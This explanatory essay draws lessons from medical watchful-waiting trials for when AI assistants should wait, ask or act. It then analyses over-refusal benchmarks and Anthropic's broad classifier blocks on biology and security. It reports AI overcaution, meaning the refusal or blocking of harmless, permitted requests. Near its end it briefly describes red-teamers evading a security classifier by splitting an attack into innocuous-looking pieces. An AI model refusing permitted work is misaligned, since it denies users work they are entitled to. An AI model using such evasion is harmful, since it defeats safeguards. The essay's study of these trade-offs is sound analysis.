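Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that they never cause harm, while surgery and radiotherapy often do. The British ProtecT trial compared these two treatments with monitoring. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after a median of 15 years. The researchers enrolled 1,643 men aged 50 to 69 whose cancer was found through a blood test for PSA, a protein the prostate makes, and had not visibly spread. They randomly assigned 545 to monitoring, 553 to surgery and 545 to radiotherapy.

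Men in the monitoring group had a PSA test every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. A 50% rise within a year, or any concern from the patient or doctor, triggered a review. The review could lead to more monitoring, further tests or treatment.

After 15 years, prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the men in the monitoring group, 2.2% in the surgery group and 2.9% in the radiotherapy group, differences that could easily be due to chance. By then, 61% of the monitoring group had had surgery or radiotherapy. About 30% had done so within three years, often without any evidence that the cancer had progressed, and Hamdy and colleagues think this was probably because patients or doctors were anxious. A quarter of the monitoring group were alive after 15 years without having had surgery, radiotherapy or hormone treatment.

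The trial therefore compares a policy of waiting with a policy of treating at once, and provides little evidence about what would happen to men who never had treatment. It also does not prove that the policies are equally safe. Only 45 men died of prostate cancer, so the results are compatible with surgery cutting the death rate by 69% or raising it by 39%. The cancer spread to other parts of the body in 9.4% of the monitoring group, about twice the share in the other groups. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* cautions against taking the similar death rates to mean that every outcome was equivalent.

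Counting deaths also leaves out the main reason to wait, which is to avoid the side effects of treatment. *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* reports that surgery harmed sexual function and bladder control more than monitoring did, and that radiotherapy harmed sexual and bowel function more than monitoring did. According to Cancer World, urinary and sexual problems may last for up to 12 years. Men could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same trial, depending on whether they care more about avoiding these problems or about stopping the cancer from spreading.

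The decision to start dialysis is much more urgent. When the kidneys of someone in intensive care fail suddenly, a dialysis machine can clean the blood, but the kidneys may recover without it. The STARRT-AKI trial tested whether starting early saves lives in patients who do not yet have an emergency reason for dialysis. According to *Trajectories of fluid management after the initiation of renal replacement therapy*, doctors started dialysis within 12 hours in one group. In the other, they waited for urgent signs or, after 72 hours, used their own judgement.

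Nearly all the patients in the early group had dialysis, compared with 62% in the waiting group, NEJM Journal Watch reports. Some of the other 38% will have died before they could start, but many avoided an invasive treatment. Deaths within 90 days were the same in both groups. *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy*, which covers 2,927 patients, estimates the difference at 0.13 percentage points, with a range of about 3 points either way. A difference of 3 points would still matter in patients this ill.

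Early dialysis also did harm that a comparison of deaths alone would have missed. AJMC's *When should renal replacement therapy start after acute kidney injury* reports that, among patients who survived at least 90 days, 10.4% of the early group still depended on dialysis, compared with 6.0% of the waiting group. Adverse events affected 23.0% of the early group and 16.5% of the waiting group.

Two earlier trials, ELAIN and AKIKI, had reached opposite conclusions about early dialysis. *Renal Replacement Techniques in Septic Shock* describes what each meant by "early" and "late". In ELAIN, which had 231 patients at one hospital, the late group started dialysis within 12 hours of reaching the most severe stage of kidney injury, and more of them died than in the early group. In AKIKI, which had 620 patients at several hospitals, the early group started within 6 hours of reaching that stage and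 did no better than patients who waited for danger signs. ELAIN's late group and AKIKI's early group therefore followed nearly the same schedule. A claim about whether waiting is safe is hard to interpret unless it includes the two starting times being compared.

There is also a limit to how long dialysis should be delayed. The AKIKI 2 trial enrolled patients whose dialysis had already been delayed until they had passed little urine for three days or had a very high level of urea, a waste product, in the blood. Researchers randomly assigned 278 of them either to start dialysis then or to wait for a more dangerous sign, such as fluid in the lungs. The NHS's summary, *Comparison of two delayed strategies for renal replacement therapy initiation*, reports that the longer wait brought no benefit and may have done harm.

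### Two trials that favoured early treatment

Smouldering myeloma is a disorder of blood cells that causes no symptoms but can turn into myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Doctors have traditionally monitored it. In the AQUILA trial (Dimopoulos and colleagues, *Daratumumab or Active Monitoring for High-Risk Smoldering Multiple Myeloma*, 2024), 390 people at high risk of progression received either the drug daratumumab for up to three years or monitoring alone. After five years, 63% of the treated group were alive and had not progressed, compared with 41% of the monitored group. Overall survival was also higher in the treated group, at 93% compared with 87%, although this comparison is based on only 41 deaths across both groups.

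The main outcome was progression or death. Because doctors can diagnose progression from blood tests or scans before the patient feels ill, this outcome doesn't measure how much better or longer people lived. It also leaves out the burden of treatment on people who would have stayed well anyway. About two in five monitored patients had not progressed after five years, and similar people in the treated group took a drug they did not need in that time. Serious side effects or illnesses affected 40% of the treated group and 30% of the monitored group.

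Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors usually wait for symptoms such as breathlessness before replacing the valve. In the EARLY TAVR trial, Généreux and colleagues tested replacing it before any symptoms appeared, by inserting a new valve through a blood vessel. They published the results in 2024 as *Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Replacement for Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis*. Of 901 patients, 455 had the valve replaced early and 446 had monitoring. Over a median of 3.8 years, 27% of the early group and 45% of the monitored group died, had a stroke or went into hospital unexpectedly with a heart or circulation problem.

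Nearly all of that difference came from hospital admissions, which affected 21% of the early group and 42% of the monitored group. Deaths were similar, at 8.4% and 9.2%. Some of the admissions were a predictable part of waiting, because the policy was to wait for symptoms and people with new heart symptoms often end up in hospital. Admissions are still unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, but a reader who sees only the combined figure could easily conclude that early replacement saved many lives.

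By the end of the trial, 87% of the monitored group had had the valve replaced. Waiting spared few people the procedure, which removes most of the argument for waiting. In ProtecT and STARRT-AKI, by contrast, nearly 40% of the waiting group never had the treatment. The valve trial does not settle whether every patient with a narrowed valve should have it replaced early. Allmark, Taylor and colleagues (2026) note in *Factors influencing the decision to accept or decline aortic valve replacement* that several small trials found better outcomes with early replacement, while a more recent one found no benefit. They interviewed people involved in EASY-AS, a larger trial that is still recruiting.

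### What studies of delayed treatment show

Researchers cannot ethically assign cancer patients to delayed treatment, so they study delays that happen anyway. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020) combined 34 such studies, covering seven cancers and nearly 1.3 million patients. Each four-week delay in surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher death rate. For drug treatments, the estimated increases ranged from 1% to 28%.

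These percentages are relative to a patient's existing risk. Hanna and colleagues assume that 12% of women with breast cancer die when surgery is prompt. An 8% increase in the death rate would raise that to about 13%, or one more death for every hundred women. A health service that delayed everyone by four weeks would cause many deaths, but an individual patient might reasonably accept the added risk to get a second opinion.

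Ungvari and colleagues published three more meta-analyses in 2025: *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer*, *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* and *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes*. The table shows how much higher the death rate was after a four-week delay, with the range of statistical uncertainty in brackets.

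| Cancer | Deaths from any cause | Deaths from that cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 12% (8% to 15%) | 20% (6% to 36%) |
| Colorectal | 14% (9% to 18%) | 7% (−2% to 18%) |
| Lung | 0% (−1% to 2%) | No estimate |

For colorectal cancer, Ungvari and colleagues also give an overall increase of 12%. That figure combines deaths from any cause with deaths from the cancer and counts some groups of patients in both categories, so the separate figures are more informative. If delay kills by letting a tumour grow, it should raise deaths from the cancer by a larger percentage than deaths from all causes, because delaying cancer treatment shouldn't cause more heart attacks or road accidents. The breast cancer estimates fit this pattern, but the colorectal estimates show the opposite, which suggests that some patients waited longer because they were already frail and then died of something else.

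Neither comparison is conclusive. The estimate for deaths from breast cancer rests on only five sets of results, three of them from the same study of 3,368 women. The ranges are also wide enough that the true pattern for colorectal cancer could be the same as for breast cancer.

The effect of delay varies even more among other cancers. *Delayed care for patients with newly diagnosed cancer due to COVID-19* (2021), a French analysis, found estimates ranging from a 0.5% higher risk of death for each week of delay to a 169% higher risk after 12 weeks. It lists slow-growing lymphomas and low-risk prostate cancer as exceptions to the finding that delay is generally harmful. Hanna and colleagues left prostate cancer out of their review because delays of a few weeks probably don't affect survival.

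### When the sickest patients go first

The lung cancer result does not show that delay is harmless. The 16 sets of results behind the average vary widely: a four-week delay was associated with a 32% lower death rate in one and a rate more than twice as high in another. Ungvari and colleagues also cite an American study of nearly 700,000 patients in which those who waited more than four weeks were less likely to die, whatever the stage of their cancer. Leaving a tumour untreated is unlikely to make it less dangerous. A more likely explanation is that doctors often treat the sickest patients first, and those patients are also the most likely to die.

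This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor, here the urgency of the case, affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose a hospital has 100 urgent patients and 100 stable ones, and late treatment raises the risk of death by 5 percentage points for everyone. The hospital treats most of the urgent patients first.

| | Treated promptly | Treated late |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 48 of 80 die (60%) | 13 of 20 die (65%) |
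| Stable patients | 4 of 20 die (20%) | 20 of 80 die (25%) |
| All patients | 52 of 100 die (52%) | 33 of 100 die (33%) |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that delay saves lives. Researchers can correct for this by comparing patients of similar urgency, but only if the records show how urgent each case was. A doctor may move a patient up the list because the patient looks grey and short of breath, without ever recording the reason.

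Hanna and colleagues call this the waiting time paradox. For colon, lung and cervical cancer, they accepted only studies that had checked for it, for example by separately analysing patients who were treated or died very soon after diagnosis. Another bias can similarly hide harm. Patients are counted as treated late only if they survive a long wait, so those with the fastest-growing tumours may be missing from that group.

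Confounding can also make delay look more harmful than it is. Some patients wait because a heart condition needs attention before surgery, and that condition may kill them later. Hanna and colleagues consider this kind of error the most basic limitation of their review, even though they included only studies that adjusted for age, cancer stage and either other illnesses or general fitness. There is good evidence that delay does harm in breast cancer and many kinds of surgery, but the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

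Delay can also have different causes. Hanna and colleagues list further scans, treatment for other illnesses, and queues for an operating theatre. Further scans may provide information that improves the treatment, which waiting in a queue does not. The studies mostly measure the total wait, so they can't show whether a particular scan was worth the time it took.

### What an assistant can borrow

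An assistant that decides to wait should have a list of triggers for acting, as the doctors in AKIKI did. Suppose the traveller's meeting in Edinburgh is not yet confirmed, and the assistant holds off buying the ticket. It should buy if the fare rises by more than a set amount, if few seats are left, or if the organiser confirms. Software can check these things every hour with almost no effort, which makes watchful waiting more attractive for an assistant than for a hospital.

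Whoever is watching must also be able to recognise the triggers. Doctors told the patients Allmark and colleagues interviewed to look out for symptoms, but some of the patients were unsure what the symptoms were. An assistant that asks the traveller to "let me know if anything changes" makes the same mistake, because the traveller may not realise that a half-hour change to the meeting rules out the only cheap train.

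AKIKI 2 also supports setting a deadline. Patients can still look stable after the best time to treat them has passed, and a fare can stay the same until the train is full. If no trigger has occurred by Wednesday noon, the assistant should decide with what it knows.

How long an assistant waits should depend on the task, since a month's delay appears to matter a great deal for breast cancer and hardly at all for low-risk prostate cancer. An assistant that always waited up to an hour for a reply would wait far too long when a concert is selling out and give up needlessly soon when booking next year's holiday. Its designer also needs to know how often the action proves unnecessary. If nearly nine in ten travellers who postpone a booking go on to make it, as with the heart valves, postponing avoids few unnecessary bookings.

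The problem of the sickest patients also affects studies of an assistant's records. A good assistant asks more questions about difficult requests, and difficult requests go wrong more often. Tasks with questions could therefore turn out worse in the records than tasks without them, even if every question helped. Comparing requests of similar difficulty would reduce the error, and deciding at random whether the assistant asks would largely remove it. Gulati and colleagues did something similar by controlling when agents received missing information.

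### Where the comparison breaks down

The consequences of a medical decision can take years to appear. The ProtecT trial took 15 years to show that few men in any group died of prostate cancer, and both scanning and treatment improved during that time. An assistant may make thousands of similar decisions in a day and learn the results within a week, so its developers can directly measure how much harm delay does in each kind of task. They have less excuse for relying on a figure from elsewhere.

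Patients in these trials also knew that they might have to wait, and agreed to it. According to *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety*, the ProtecT researchers warned men that a cancer under monitoring might progress unnoticed until it was too late to cure. In Britain, 422 of the 1,391 people eligible for EASY-AS declined to take part, most often because they didn't want an early valve replacement. Of the 25 participants Allmark and colleagues interviewed, 16 preferred early treatment and two preferred to wait. Unlike these patients, a traveller who asks an assistant for a ticket and hears nothing may assume that the assistant has bought it. An assistant that intends to wait should say so and explain what it is waiting for.

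A doctor who waits can also use a later scan to see whether a tumour has grown, but waiting won't tell an assistant which fare a traveller prefers if the traveller has never thought about it. The medical evidence therefore applies mainly to uncertainty about facts.

Many of an assistant's actions are also much easier to reverse than surgery. Monitoring did well for prostate cancer partly because surgery can leave a man incontinent, and no later operation reliably undoes that. A doctor's reasons for holding back apply to buying a non-refundable ticket or deleting a file, but not to drafting an email that the user can throw away.

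Finally, hospitals and public registers record deaths, so researchers can count them even when a patient has moved away. An assistant's needless delays and questions usually leave no such record. Even when medical researchers follow patients for years, their choice of which outcome to measure could make waiting look better or worse. An assistant's developers have to decide which losses to record before they can compare waiting with acting.

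## Refusals of harmless requests

Rates of over-refusal, one kind of excessive caution, are much easier to find than figures on needless questions or waiting, but they are also easy to misread. They depend heavily on which requests the testers chose, and many refusals come from a filter around the model rather than from the model itself.

### How testers count refusals

Suppose the traveller's laptop freezes on the train and they ask the assistant how to kill a process. "Kill" is the usual word for forcing a program to stop, but a model that has learned to avoid violence may refuse. Röttger and colleagues built XSTest in 2023 to measure this mistake. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first test devoted to over-refusal, with 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. It tested 32 models and found that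 the safer ones also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

The measured refusal rate depends on how testers identify refusals. A simple method is to search for stock openings such as "I'm sorry, but". Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared this with a more careful method on 7,664 prompts from ten public tests. Two judge models from companies other than the tested model's developer read each reply, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both judges classed it as one. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase search but 20.9% by the judges' count, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. The search undercounted refusals by Claude Opus 5, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because that model refuses in a conversational tone that the search misses.

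The table gives some of Jordan's results as the percentage of prompts that each model itself refused. The first three tests contain requests that the test makers considered harmless, while the last contains harmful requests, which a model should refuse.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
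| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |

Models now score almost the same on XSTest, but their scores still differ on FalseReject and on OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult subset of OR-Bench. A model's over-refusal rate depends on the test. Opus 5, for example, refuses 0.4% of harmless prompts on one test and 15.7% on another. Neither figure estimates how often it refuses ordinary users, because the harder tests consist of prompts that models are likely to refuse by mistake.

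The table also suggests that a model may be able to refuse fewer harmless requests without answering many more harmful ones. Haiku 4.5 refuses 3 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than Gemini 3 Flash, but 26 points more of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in topic and wording, but Gemini 3 Flash seems better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

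Users can retry after a refusal, but when Jordan sent the refused harmless prompts four more times, the models usually refused again. Estimates of how often a model gave mixed replies range from about 1% of prompts to about a third, depending on the model and on how one handles replies that the judges disagreed about.

### Three places where a request can fail

A commercial assistant usually consists of more than one model. A separate input classifier may first check a request for signs of misuse and block it before or while the main model replies. If the request gets through, the main model may write a refusal itself. An output filter may also withhold a reply that the model has already written. The user gets no answer in any of these cases, and a benchmark may record all three as the same kind of refusal.

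Jordan told the layers apart by the codes that the companies' systems return with each reply. Across all 7,664 prompts, the classifier in front of Opus 5 stopped 794 requests and the model refused 790. The tests' makers had labelled 517 of the 794 requests stopped by the classifier as harmless. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier stopped 17.4% of prompts and Opus 5 refused a further 6.2%, so the classifier accounts for nearly three quarters of the failures.

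Opus 5 itself refuses the fewest OR-Bench-Hard prompts of the six models, but with classifier blocks included, it fails to answer 23.6% of them, more than any model except Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Classifiers blocked far fewer requests to the other models: 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol across all the tests, 38 and 19 for the two Gemini models, and none for Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. Output filters accounted for only four cases across all the tests.

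A developer who wants to reduce over-refusal needs to know which layer causes it. Training the model to refuse less, which a later section describes, could lower the 6.2% but would not change the 17.4%.

### The model without its filters

Companies also publish their own figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic tested the model on harmful requests and on requests that are sensitive in subject but appropriate to answer, both across the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. It first ran both sets through the API, the connection that developers' software uses, with no other instructions. It also ran them with the system prompt from claude.ai, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model on its consumer website.

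The first two columns of figures show the percentage of benign requests the model refused. The last two show the percentage of harmful requests for which its reply helped with the harm. Lower is better throughout.

| Model | Benign refused, API | Benign refused, claude.ai | Harmful assisted, API | Harmful assisted, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0.34 | 5.33 | 0.47 |
| Opus 5 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 3.66 | 1.46 |
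| Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 1.54 | 3.33 | 0.80 |
| Fable 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 3.06 | 0.46 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03 | – | 2.91 | – |

A model can refuse fewer benign requests than another without assisting with more harmful ones. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 does better than Sonnet 5 on both counts. In other comparisons, the two errors appear to trade off. On the API, Fable 5.1 refuses the fewest benign requests but assists with the most harmful ones, and the claude.ai instructions make every model refuse more benign requests and assist with fewer harmful ones.

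Anthropic grades replies for the harmful column conservatively, so the standard is stricter than it looks. Many of the replies it counted against Fable 5.1 discouraged drug use while giving procedural detail. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely, which some public health workers would call a good answer.

All these rates exclude the classifiers that Anthropic runs in its products. The 0% for Fable 5.1 therefore means that the model by itself refused none of the benign test requests. The classifiers may still block a user's harmless request, especially in biology and computer security.

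### Biology

RefusalBench, which Weidener and colleagues ran in May 2026, tests models on protein design. It has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set asks for the same kind of work on a benign target, a borderline one and a dual-use one, meaning that the work could serve either medicine or a weapon. In one set, the task is to design a small protein that binds tightly to a target. The benign target is EGFR, a human protein, the borderline one comes from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use one is a bacterial toxin under US government control. Because the tasks match, a difference in refusals within a set should come from the target.

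Weidener and colleagues gave each prompt to 19 models five times, and three judge models classified the replies. The share of prompts that a model refused outright ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. If the other models refused 10% of the time, Anthropic's would refuse 70% of the time. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only four Anthropic models. Given the statistical uncertainty, the 70% in this example could be anywhere from 39% to 90%.

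Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's service as a whole rather than to the models' judgement. The judges coded 99.8% of the Anthropic refusals as safety policy, and these refusals seemed to follow a few set templates. Changing the system prompt moved refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. This evidence is weaker than Jordan's, which came from the companies' own codes. A model that already refused nearly everything would also barely respond to a new system prompt.

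A refusal rate can't show whether a model refuses the right things. Weidener and colleagues therefore also use Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = (share of risky prompts refused) − (share of harmless prompts refused)

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing, and 1 if it perfectly separates dual-use prompts from harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh in how much it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus without refusing any more of the dual-use prompts. By the formula, this means it refused more of the harmless ones.

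J is also biased, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success. A protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, for example, might be the start of an antidote. Half of the leading models gave partial help, with reservations, on some dual-use prompts, and a score that counts only refusals can't capture that.

### Fable 5 and its fallbacks

The best-documented case of deliberate over-refusal is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with unusually broad classifiers. They covered computer security, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training a competitor on its answers. Flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of being refused, and users were notified. Anthropic tuned the classifiers conservatively, knowing that they would catch harmless requests, and reported that they fired in fewer than 5%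 of sessions.

That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and it averages over all users. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers fired in every one of them, the average could still be below 5%, while a biologist would hardly ever get an answer from Fable. In practice, Fable 5 fell back for most requests about biology and chemistry. The classifiers caused this, not the model, whose own over-refusal rates Anthropic described as very low in its June system card.

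At the launch, Anthropic said it blocked so much biology because it was concerned that well-resourced groups would try to use its models for highly dangerous research, and because the models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell in a virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Anthropic's models beat specialised ones without any training for the task, and the same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

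Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) added that it can be hard to tell from a request alone whether its purpose is good or bad. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Someone planning an attack can describe the work as ordinary research, and a skilled group will know how to do this.

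Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. The broad block was better than that delay even for biologists, who would have been using Opus 4.8 in either case. An argument from irreversibility, much like Arrow and Fisher's, also supports the block. Anthropic did learn something in the meantime, and it can unblock a topic whenever it likes, but it can't take back instructions that someone has already used.

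Anthropic used what it learned in the August update. It rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should flag, described the harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

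If the new classifier flags only requests that the old one also flagged, then about 85% of biology fallbacks at launch were on requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer two months later. The better classifier did not exist in June, so this doesn't prove that the launch was a mistake. But comparing the launch with a delay isn't enough to judge it, because Anthropic could also have launched on the same day with a somewhat narrower block. Whether that would have been better depends on how much harm the extra blocking prevented. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags dangerous research, but it gives no figure for how much either version missed.

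Anthropic has kept a wide safety margin for longer in computer security. It writes that Fable 5.1's classifiers, released in September, flag fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. The Fable 5.1 classifiers let anyone look for weaknesses in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but block the same search in compiled programs because attackers more often work without the source. In November, Anthropic kept strong safeguards in both fields and let organisations apply for the less restricted Mythos through expanded verification programmes, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

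### What a block costs the user

When the question is easy, a fallback to another model harms the user much less than a refusal. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi finds Fable 5 noticeably slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8, and thinks people often don't need it. Someone who asks what a raised potassium reading means probably loses nothing if Opus answers instead.

The loss is greater on hard tasks, where the stronger model would have made a difference. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, the same model, because security classifiers fired on tasks unrelated to security.

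Developers could lose more than ordinary users did. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a flagged request sent through the API got no answer unless the developer had switched the fallback on. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, explains that such a refusal arrives as a successful response with a marker inside it. A program that checks only for errors would carry on as though the work were done. People who test models for a living had to search logs to find out which model they were grading, because Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch to Opus there and not in the answer.

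Small error rates also add up over a long job. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of design tools, a refusal at any step ends the whole run. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of a false block, the run fails 39% of the time. Real blocks cluster by subject, so most jobs would finish without one, while jobs in fields where blocks are common would nearly always fail.

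### A hundred harmless requests for each harmful one

Harmful requests are hard to block without also blocking many harmless ones, simply because most requests are harmless. Suppose an assistant receives ten million requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and blocks 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

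A flag raises the probability that a request is harmful from 0.01% to 0.94%. By the same threshold doctors use for treatment, blocking is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above l / (l + b), where l is the loss from blocking a harmless request and b is the benefit of stopping a harmful one. At 0.94%, b has to be at least 105 times l. Defending this classifier therefore means accepting that stopping one harmful request is worth turning away 105 people who meant no harm.

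Suppose that blocking a request costs users $105 in time and trouble. If the block has a one in a million chance of preventing a billion dollars' worth of damage, it is worth $1,000 on average, well above its cost. If the chance is one in a hundred million, it is worth only $10. Nobody knows the real chance for requests about biological weapons to within a factor of a hundred, so people who agree about everything else can reasonably disagree about whether to block them. Requests for help with petty fraud are easier to judge, because there is no possible billion-dollar loss to justify a block.

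If a blocked request falls back to a weaker model, and getting that model's answer is a fifth as bad for the user as getting none, the break-even point drops from 105 to 21. This fallback is probably the best part of Anthropic's case. It works only if the weaker model is of little use to an attacker, which is why the company picks one with less ability in the blocked fields.

The ratio of 105 is an average and a poor guide to how wide a safety margin should be. The table compares the classifier above with two others on the same ten million requests.

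| Classifier | Harmful stopped | Harmless blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 105 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 10% | 990 | 999,900 | 1,010 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.15% | 950 | 14,999 | 16 |

Moving from the first classifier to the second stops 40 more harmful requests but blocks 899,910 more harmless ones, or about 22,500 for each additional harmful request stopped. Someone who accepts the average of 1,010 harmless requests blocked per harmful one stopped might well reject that. The third classifier makes 85% fewer false blocks than the first and stops just as many harmful requests. Preferring it to the first requires no value judgement, though building it takes time and skill.

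Figures from test sets need the same correction, because test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic. In the system card, the claude.ai instructions cut Fable 5.1's harmful replies by 4.86 percentage points and raised its refusals of benign requests by 0.34 points. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same changes would mean about 700 extra refusals for each harmful reply avoided. The true number is surely lower, because the benign test requests all touch on sensitive subjects and most real ones don't.

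The share of harmful requests also differs by field and by user. If one request in 100 were harmful, the first classifier would block about one harmless request for each harmful one it stopped, and few people would object. Among scientists whose identity and workplace Anthropic has checked, the share might be one in a million, and the classifier would then block more than 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. These scientists also lose the most when the classifier sends them to a weaker model, so a programme that verifies researchers and then relaxes the filter for them makes sense.

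The assumed 95% is too generous when attackers are determined. When Anthropic had outside testers try to get past Fable 5.1's security classifiers, one firm reported 11 possible breaks after about 74 hours. In ten of them, the testers hid their purpose from Fable by splitting the attack into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of the ten ended in a working attack, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well without Fable. A classifier that judges one request at a time will mostly stop people who state their purpose. Stopping a request also achieves less than the formula's value of b implies if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

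### Why these rates reveal little about asking

Fable's classifiers can only let a request through or divert it, whereas a pharmacist who is unsure about a purchase can ask what it is for. Asking might not have helped much, because a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker would both claim to be working on vaccines. The verification programmes gather information that a question in the chat could not, because an employer's confirmation is harder to fake.

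The traveller has no reason to lie about which fare they want, so uncertainty about a person's preferences should be treated differently from uncertainty about their motives. Even if a company is right to block many virology requests, its assistant may still need to ask more questions, or fewer, before spending someone's money.

The tests are also designed not to count questions as refusals. In Jordan's study, the judges had a separate label for replies that asked the user something instead of doing the task. An assistant that answered every prompt in XSTest with a needless question would get a perfect score. The prompts also don't require the assistant to check a calendar or make a purchase, and nothing is lost if the answer comes late.

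Comparing models across studies doesn't show whether refusing harmless requests and asking questions go together, because Gemini 3 Flash is the only model that both Jordan and Gulati and colleagues tested. It refused few harmless requests and never asked a question in the office tasks. Most of Opus 5's failures on OR-Bench-Hard came from a classifier that cannot ask questions.

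## Testing whether agents ask and act at the right times

To test whether an agent asks at the right times, researchers need tasks in which something is missing and a standard for what the agent should do about it. Decision theory supplies the standard. Calibrated willingness to act means acting when the expected gain from more information is smaller than its full cost, and gathering information when it is larger. An agent should therefore gather information if, for some way g of doing so,

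VoI(g) > interruption(g) + effort(g) + delay(g)

Otherwise the agent should take the action that is best given its current beliefs, which may be to do nothing. The option g can be asking a question, looking through the records, waiting up to a time limit, or several of these together. The terms on the right are the burden on the person, the agent's time and computing, and the expected loss from delay.

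### Why accurate confidence is not enough

An assistant's confidence is accurate if the things it is 80% sure of are true 80% of the time. In all four versions of the ticket purchase in the table, the assistant is 80% sure which fare the traveller wants, and that confidence is accurate. The right fare is worth 10. The traveller always answers correctly when asked, but asking subtracts 1 for the interruption.

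| Version | Value of buying now | Value of asking first | Better move | Loss from the other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless if wrong: a wrong fare is worth 0 | 8 | 9 | Ask | 1 |
| Exchangeable: the traveller keeps 8 from a wrong fare | 9.6 | 9 | Buy | 0.6 |
| Slow reply: a wrong fare is worth 0, and a four-hour wait loses 2 | 8 | 7 | Buy | 1 |
| Expensive mistake: a wrong fare costs 50 | −2 | 9 | Ask | 11 |

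An assistant that considered only its confidence would do the same thing in all four versions and be wrong in two of them. An assistant still needs accurate confidence, though. If it were 99% sure but right only 80% of the time, it would value an immediate purchase in the last version at 9.4 and buy, although the purchase is worth −2.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their behaviour when mistakes become more serious. The models took exams on which a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0. A model with confidence c should answer if c is at least λ / (1 + λ), which has the same form as a doctor's treatment threshold. The model's threshold is 50% when a mistake loses 1 point and about 99% when a mistake loses 100.

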